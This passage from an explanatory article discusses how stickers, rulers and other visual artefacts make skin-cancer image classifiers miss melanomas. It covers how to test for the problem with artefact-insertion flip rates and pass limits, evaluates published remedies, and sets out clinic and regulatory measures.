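The coloured-patch experiment by Nauta and colleagues was research, not a product test, but it shows which entries a report needs and which are easy to leave out.

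| Entry | Coloured-patch experiment |
|---|---|
| Classifier and decision threshold | VGG16, one training run, threshold 0.4 |
| Artefact, and the reason for choosing it | Coloured patches, in 46% of benign training images and no malignant ones |
| Placement | Beside the lesion, with 131 overlapping cases excluded by eye |
| Number of cancers | 361, of which the classifier detected 320 before insertion |
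| Flips and reverse flips | 251 and 0 |
| Overall flip rate | 69.5% |
| Flip rate among detected cancers | 78% (95% interval 74% to 83%) |
| Controls | Same area filled with generated skin, but no flip rate given; no neutral object or harmless changes |
| Pass limit | None |

A developer could pass the test by inserting only harmless artefacts, so the report should list how often each known artefact appears with each diagnosis in the training data. Readers can then see whether the developer left out an artefact that appears almost only beside benign lesions.

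Counts are more useful than percentages alone because readers can use them to catch mistakes, such as the one Nauta and colleagues made in describing their 69.5%.

When testing a finished product, the experimenter should insert the artefact before any automatic cropping, colour correction or quality check, because those steps can change its effect. The test report should give the product's version number and the flip rates at a few thresholds near the one in use.

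### Setting a pass limit

There seems to be no agreed limit for an acceptable flip rate. A developer can derive one by running the missed-cancer formula backwards, starting from the number of extra missed cancers that a clinic would tolerate:

largest acceptable fall in sensitivity = (tolerated extra misses) / (number of cancers × share with the artefact)

Suppose the clinic would tolerate two extra missed cancers per 1,000. The last column uses the rule of three to estimate how many detected cancers the test needs if none of them flips.

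| Share of cancers with the artefact | Largest acceptable fall in sensitivity | Detected cancers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 percentage points | about 15 |
| 10% | 2 percentage points | about 150 |
| 100% | 0.2 percentage points | about 1,500 |

The first row shows how a developer could set the limit too loosely. A classifier that loses 20 points of sensitivity would pass if stickers appear beside 1% of cancers, but a hospital that put a sticker beside every lesion would miss 200 more cancers per 1,000. The developer should therefore base the share of cancers with stickers on the worst clinic it expects to supply, not the average one. Few developers have 1,500 detected cancers to test, so for an artefact that could appear in every image, keeping it out of the photographs by rule may be more realistic than proving it harmless.

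The classifier should pass only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the flip rate is below the limit. Suppose the limit is 2% and the test finds two flips among 150 detected cancers. The measured rate is 1.3%, but the upper 95% bound is about 4.2%, so the classifier fails. The developer should set the limit before the test, because it is easy to decide that a rate of 4% is acceptable after measuring it.

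### Why ordinary accuracy can't show that a remedy worked

If a classifier fails, the developer will probably retrain it and check its accuracy on the usual held-out images. For coloured patches, this check can't show whether retraining worked, because the archive has no images of cancers with patches.

Successfully removing a classifier's reliance on an artefact can lower its test accuracy. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* points out that a biased classifier has an unfair advantage on a test set with the same bias. After retraining removes the shortcut, the classifier loses the correct answers it got that way. A developer who picks the version with the highest accuracy may pick the one that relies most on the artefact.

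*Skin Deep Unlearning* trained a classifier on data in which rulers were strongly associated with malignancy, then tried three ways of making it ignore them. It tested each version on the same 130 lesions with and without a pasted ruler. The figures are AUCs.

| Version | Without ruler | With ruler |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.999 | 0.831 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.997 | 0.874 |
| Turning a Blind Eye | 0.992 | 0.938 |
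| Combination of the two | 0.999 | 0.958 |

On the plain images, the best and worst versions have the same AUC. Only the images with rulers show which remedy helped.

Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared network designs. Of the three networks they tested with added frames, the vision transformer had the highest F1 score on unaltered images (88.9%), but black frames changed 67% of its classifications, far more than for the other two.

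### How researchers tested the remedies

Nauta and colleagues found that replacing the patches in the training images with generated skin still left an overall flip rate of 33.5%. Researchers have proposed several other remedies, but few have been tested as directly.

| Remedy | Test | Did the test add artefacts to cancers? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding artefacts at random during training | Rulers or frames added to every test image | Yes, but the counts mix cancers and benign lesions |
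| Blacking out the skin around the lesion | Ordinary images from several collections | No |
| Penalising attention to patches | ISIC images with patches only beside benign lesions | No |
| Unlearning the artefact | The same lesions with and without ink or rulers | Yes, but the results are AUCs |
| Retraining only the last layer | Coloured patches added to half of the cancers | Yes, but the other half were different cancers |
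| Learning from a specialist teacher | Squares or noise added to both classes | Yes, but with artificial marks |

None of these tests gives a flip rate for cancers.

### Adding artefacts during training

Artefacts can't help a classifier tell the two diagnoses apart if they appear equally often with both. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues applied this idea in *targeted data augmentation*, pasting artefacts into randomly chosen training images. They added either frames or rulers to 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the images and trained three network designs at each setting.

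In the best results, the remedy cut the number of verdicts that an inserted frame changed from 1,929 to 50 in DenseNet121 (a 38-fold reduction) and from 5,014 to 87 in the vision transformer (57-fold). Almost all the original changes went from benign to malignant, so the remedy mainly prevented false alarms. Changes from malignant to benign rose from about 15 to 30 in DenseNet121 and from 0 to about 53 in the vision transformer. These are small numbers out of about 7,530 images, and they may reflect ordinary instability that the strong push towards malignant had hidden. Even so, the results are no evidence that the remedy prevents missed cancers.

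Rulers are a better guide because they mostly changed classifications from malignant to benign. This table gives the number of these changes, calculated from the published percentages.

| Network | No rulers added in training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 112 | 66 | 84 | 65 | 78 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 168 | 160 | 145 | 160 | 81 |
| Vision transformer | 177 | 24 | 26 | 281 | 8 |

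DenseNet121 improved moderately at every setting, and EfficientNet-B2 improved substantially only when every training image had an added ruler. The vision transformer improved most, but when 75% of training images had an added ruler, it did worse than before the remedy. This result contradicts the paper's conclusion that the remedy lowered the number of changed verdicts "in each case".

Putting rulers in all the training images gave the vision transformer its best result, but it also lowered the network's F1 score on unaltered images from 88.9% to 78.8%. If the network detected fewer cancers in those images, it had fewer correct verdicts to lose, which could explain part of the drop in flipped verdicts from 177 to 8. The flip rate among detected cancers would settle this, but the paper doesn't report it.

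Coloured patches would need a different procedure, because 46% of the benign images in the archive already have them. If a developer added patches to a random half of all images, 50% of cancers and about 73% of benign images would have one, so a patch would still be evidence for "benign", but much weaker evidence. In the simplified model from the first section, the best weight for the patch would be about −1.0, if patches are otherwise unrelated to the appearance of the lesion. The score of the melanoma in that example would then drop from 0.90 to 0.77 instead of to 0.31, and the classifier would still detect it.

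To remove the association completely, the developer could leave out the images that already have patches and paste patches at random onto the rest. This would discard nearly half of the benign images, but both classes would then contain the same kind of pasted patch, so the classifier couldn't use signs of pasting to tell them apart.

### Cropping the image or blacking out the skin

A sticker can't affect a classifier if it is removed from the image first. In *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification*, Maron, Hekler and colleagues (2021) trained a network to outline lesions, blacked out the rest of each image and trained classifiers on the lesions alone. They compared these with classifiers trained on whole images, using 688 test images from several sources.

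Blacking out the surrounding skin raised balanced accuracy from 66.7% to 75.6% with the HAM training data, but made little difference with ISIC images (77.4%, compared with 78.3% for whole images). The test shows that a classifier can work without the surrounding skin, but it doesn't show how many flips the method prevents.

Outlining the lesion introduces a new weakness. When Maron and colleagues replaced the network's outlines with a dermatologist's on images from the PH2 collection, the specificity of the ISIC-trained classifiers fell from 82.4% to 63.2%, while their sensitivity barely changed. The classifiers had apparently adapted to the way the network draws outlines. A sticker touching a lesion might also distort the outline, so an insertion test has to add the sticker before the program outlines the lesion. Hair, ink and rulers that lie on the lesion stay in the image even after outlining.

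Cropping can also cause missed cancers. Maron and colleagues cropped out the dark corners found in most PH2 images and tested classifiers trained on whole images. The sensitivity of the ISIC-trained classifiers fell from 82.0% to 67.5%. These classifiers may have learned to treat dark corners as a sign of melanoma and relied on them for some correct verdicts. Maron and colleagues also mention that cropping changes the resolution and may remove part of the lesion. Whatever the cause, a clinic shouldn't start cropping images for a finished classifier without first testing it on cropped images of cancers.

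### Penalising attention to the artefact

Developers can also change the training objective. They mark the artefact in each training image, and the training program penalises the network for giving those pixels too much importance. Rieger and colleagues tried this with coloured patches, but their test images came from the archive, which has no cancers with patches.

Pahde and colleagues tested such a penalty on images with pasted plasters. The penalty reduced the loss of accuracy, but their averages don't show how many melanomas the network stopped missing.

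*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026), a more recent experiment, suggests caution about how such methods seem to work. It used small pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts, including a coloured square in one corner. Training networks to concentrate on the clothing raised the share of heat-map importance that fell on it by up to 14 percentage points on average. But when the shortcut no longer matched the label, this training improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average. Changing the training images, for example by also including the clothing without its background, improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

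Even these gains are somewhat optimistic, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each method using the same test images they used to measure the gains. Pictures of clothing are also much simpler than pictures of skin lesions. But the experiment does show that a network can produce a more sensible heat map and still use the shortcut, so a heat map that no longer highlights the sticker can't replace a new insertion test.

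### Unlearning the artefact

The methods in *Skin Deep Unlearning* train one part of the network to recognise the artefact from the features the network extracts, while changing those features so that this part fails. If the features retain no information about the artefact, the part that makes the diagnosis can't use it.

For ink marks, the best method raised the AUC on marked lesions from 0.902 to 0.957. As with rulers, this was still below the AUC on plain images, so the artefacts still had some effect. Both artefacts were associated with malignancy in the training data, so the improvement is mainly a reduction in false alarms.

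The earlier *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* was much less encouraging. Its team applied Learning Not to Learn to seven artefacts at once and tested it on "trap sets", in which the association between artefacts and diagnoses is reversed between training and testing, so a classifier that relies on artefacts does badly. With the network ResNet18, the method raised the AUC only from 44.7% to 51.4%, about the same as guessing. Replacing the skin around the lesion with an average background worked better, at 62.4%. The team concluded that current methods were not ready to solve the problem.

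*Skin Deep Unlearning* objects that handling all seven artefacts together makes it impossible to tell which parts helped and which harmed. The objection is fair, but a real classifier has to handle several artefacts too. Success with one artefact at a time, on 130 clear cases, is a weaker result than success on a trap set.

### Retraining only the last layer

If a network already has separate features for lesions and patches, a developer could make it ignore the patches by retraining only its last layer, which turns those features into a classification. This needs few images and little computing time.

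Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on ISIC images with a ResNet50. They pasted coloured patches into half of the malignant validation and test images, 60 and 479 respectively. They then retrained the last layer on a small balanced set in which half the images of each class had a patch. They averaged the results over five runs.

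| Test images | Correct before retraining | Correct after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |

Before retraining, ResNet50 detected cancers with patches as often as cancers without them, whereas the VGG16 classifier of Nauta and colleagues missed most cancers once they had patches. This is a reason to doubt that every network trained on this archive has the same weakness. ResNet50 may still have had it, because the two groups contained different cancers and flipped verdicts could have gone unnoticed. It also missed over a third of the cancers without patches, so there were fewer correct verdicts that a patch could flip.

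After retraining, sensitivity rose in both groups, but the classifier now called nearly a quarter of the benign lesions without patches malignant. Retraining may have worked partly by lowering the effective decision threshold. Only 12% of the original training images were malignant, compared with half of the retraining images, and a classifier trained on a higher proportion of cancers calls more lesions malignant. Lowering the original classifier's threshold might have caught many of the same additional cancers.

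The 98.6% for cancers with patches is suspicious. A sticker doesn't make a cancer easier to recognise, yet the retrained classifier did much better with patches than without. It may have learned to treat pasted patches as a sign of malignancy, because all the patches beside cancers were pasted, while those beside benign lesions were real. The test images had the same difference, so this new shortcut would raise the test score but wouldn't help when a real sticker is beside a real melanoma.

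Le and colleagues also found that retraining set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero, including those for features that responded only to patches. But some of the remaining features responded to the lesion when there was no patch and switched to the patch when there was one. Changing the last layer can't separate the two signals in such a feature.

### Learning from a specialist teacher

In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) trained a "teacher" network on a small set of images without the shortcut. They then trained a "student" network on a larger set with the shortcut, keeping the predictions from its inner layers close to the teacher's.

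The researchers added a small square to ISIC images so that it matched the label perfectly in training, then tested with squares in both classes. When the square's position was random, ordinary training left a sensitivity gap of 84.4 percentage points between images that fitted the training pattern and images that contradicted it. With the teacher, the gap was 7.4 points, close to the 5.0 points for a network trained without squares. A simpler method, which replaces parts of training images with pieces of other images, reached 11.6 points without a teacher.

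The gap is large enough to show that the method works on artificial squares. Whether it would work on coloured patches is unknown, though a developer could easily build a clean set for the teacher by leaving out images with patches. Boland and colleagues counted seborrheic keratoses, which are harmless growths, as malignant, so the figures aren't cancer detection rates.

If a classifier fails because of coloured patches, the most direct remedy is to balance the training images, which removes the reason for learning the shortcut. Developers can combine the other methods with it. Each new version needs the same insertion test, with patches that the developer didn't use in training.

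### What a clinic can do

A clinic usually can't retrain the classifier, but it can control how the photographs are taken. The simplest rule is to take the picture before anyone attaches a sticker or draws on the skin. If staff need a sticker to identify the lesion, they can take one picture with it for the records and another without it for the classifier.

*Skin Deep Unlearning* considers it highly unrealistic to change the habits of every dermatologist, which is a good reason not to rely on such rules alone. But a hospital that introduces one product has to train its staff to use it anyway, and can easily add a short list of artefacts to keep out of the picture. The list should contain the artefacts that caused flips when that product was tested.

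The software can also check each image and refuse those with a risky artefact. Gómez-Martínez and colleagues labelled 20,211 public images for seven artefacts, which makes this check easier to build. Patches seem to be among the easiest artefacts to recognise. Two automatic methods, one using colour rules and the other a trained network, disagreed about patches in only 4 of 19,000 ISIC-2019 images.

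Their colour rules could also miss a small or pale sticker, or one lying on the lesion, because they require more than 1,250 strongly coloured pixels and ignore the area that another program has outlined as the lesion. The labels don't give an artefact's position or size, so a detector can't learn from them to distinguish a harmless speck of ink from a large mark across the lesion. Gómez-Martínez and colleagues didn't test whether rejecting images prevents missed diagnoses.

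If a tenth of cancers had a patch, a detector that caught 95% of the patches could in theory cut the extra missed cancers from the earlier estimate of 70 per 1,000 to about 3 or 4. This assumes that staff retake the rejected pictures or a clinician assesses the patient. Rejecting every image with an artefact wouldn't be practical, because more than half of the ISIC-2019 images show hair.

### When to repeat the test

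A test result applies to one version of the classifier, and a new version can behave very differently. When Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues raised the share of training images with added rulers from 50% to 75%, the number of their vision transformer's verdicts that an inserted ruler changed to benign rose from 26 to 281. The model's F1 score on unaltered images changed by less than two points, so a routine accuracy check might not have raised any concern. The developer should therefore repeat the insertion test after every update that changes the network, the threshold or the processing of images.

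A new camera is another reason to repeat the test, because it may change the colours of both the lesion and the artefact. *Skin Deep Unlearning* reports an attempt to make classifiers ignore differences between instruments, using image size as a stand-in for the instrument. On ordinary photographs from another source, one method raised the AUC of the network ResNeXt-101 from 0.768 to 0.857, but lowered that of ResNet-101 from 0.704 to 0.617. Developers therefore can't assume that training with such a method will make a classifier work well with a new camera.

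A clinic won't have images of hundreds of confirmed cancers on the day it starts using a new camera. Until it has them, a clinician could review the images that the classifier labels benign.

### What regulators ask for

Boland and colleagues summarise the main requirements. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, including those in healthcare, to test and monitor them for bias. In its guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks developers to explain their performance measures and how they will deal with newly discovered sources of bias and tell users about biases that could affect the product. In this summary, the requirements concern bias and safety in general, and none mentions artefact insertion. A developer could use an insertion test to help meet them, but could also submit other evidence.

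The European requirements will also take effect later than planned. Boland and colleagues expected the AI Act to apply from 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The later date probably applies to a skin cancer classifier, because medical devices are among the products that already have their own EU safety laws.

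Boland and colleagues add that the FDA often requires a new product to show "practical equivalence" to an existing one that does the same task. This comparison could give false reassurance about cancers missed because of artefacts. If both products were trained on the same public archive, they could share the same weakness and perform equally well on test images that never show a cancer beside a sticker.

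A regulator could close this gap by asking for a count of each visible artefact by diagnosis in the training data, and for an insertion test on confirmed cancers for every artefact that appears mostly or only with benign cases. The pass limit for the test would be written down in advance. Journals could ask for the same information from authors who use CLEAR Derm, a reporting checklist for studies of image-based AI in dermatology. The count takes little work, and for the ISIC archive it would have revealed the problem before anyone trained a classifier.
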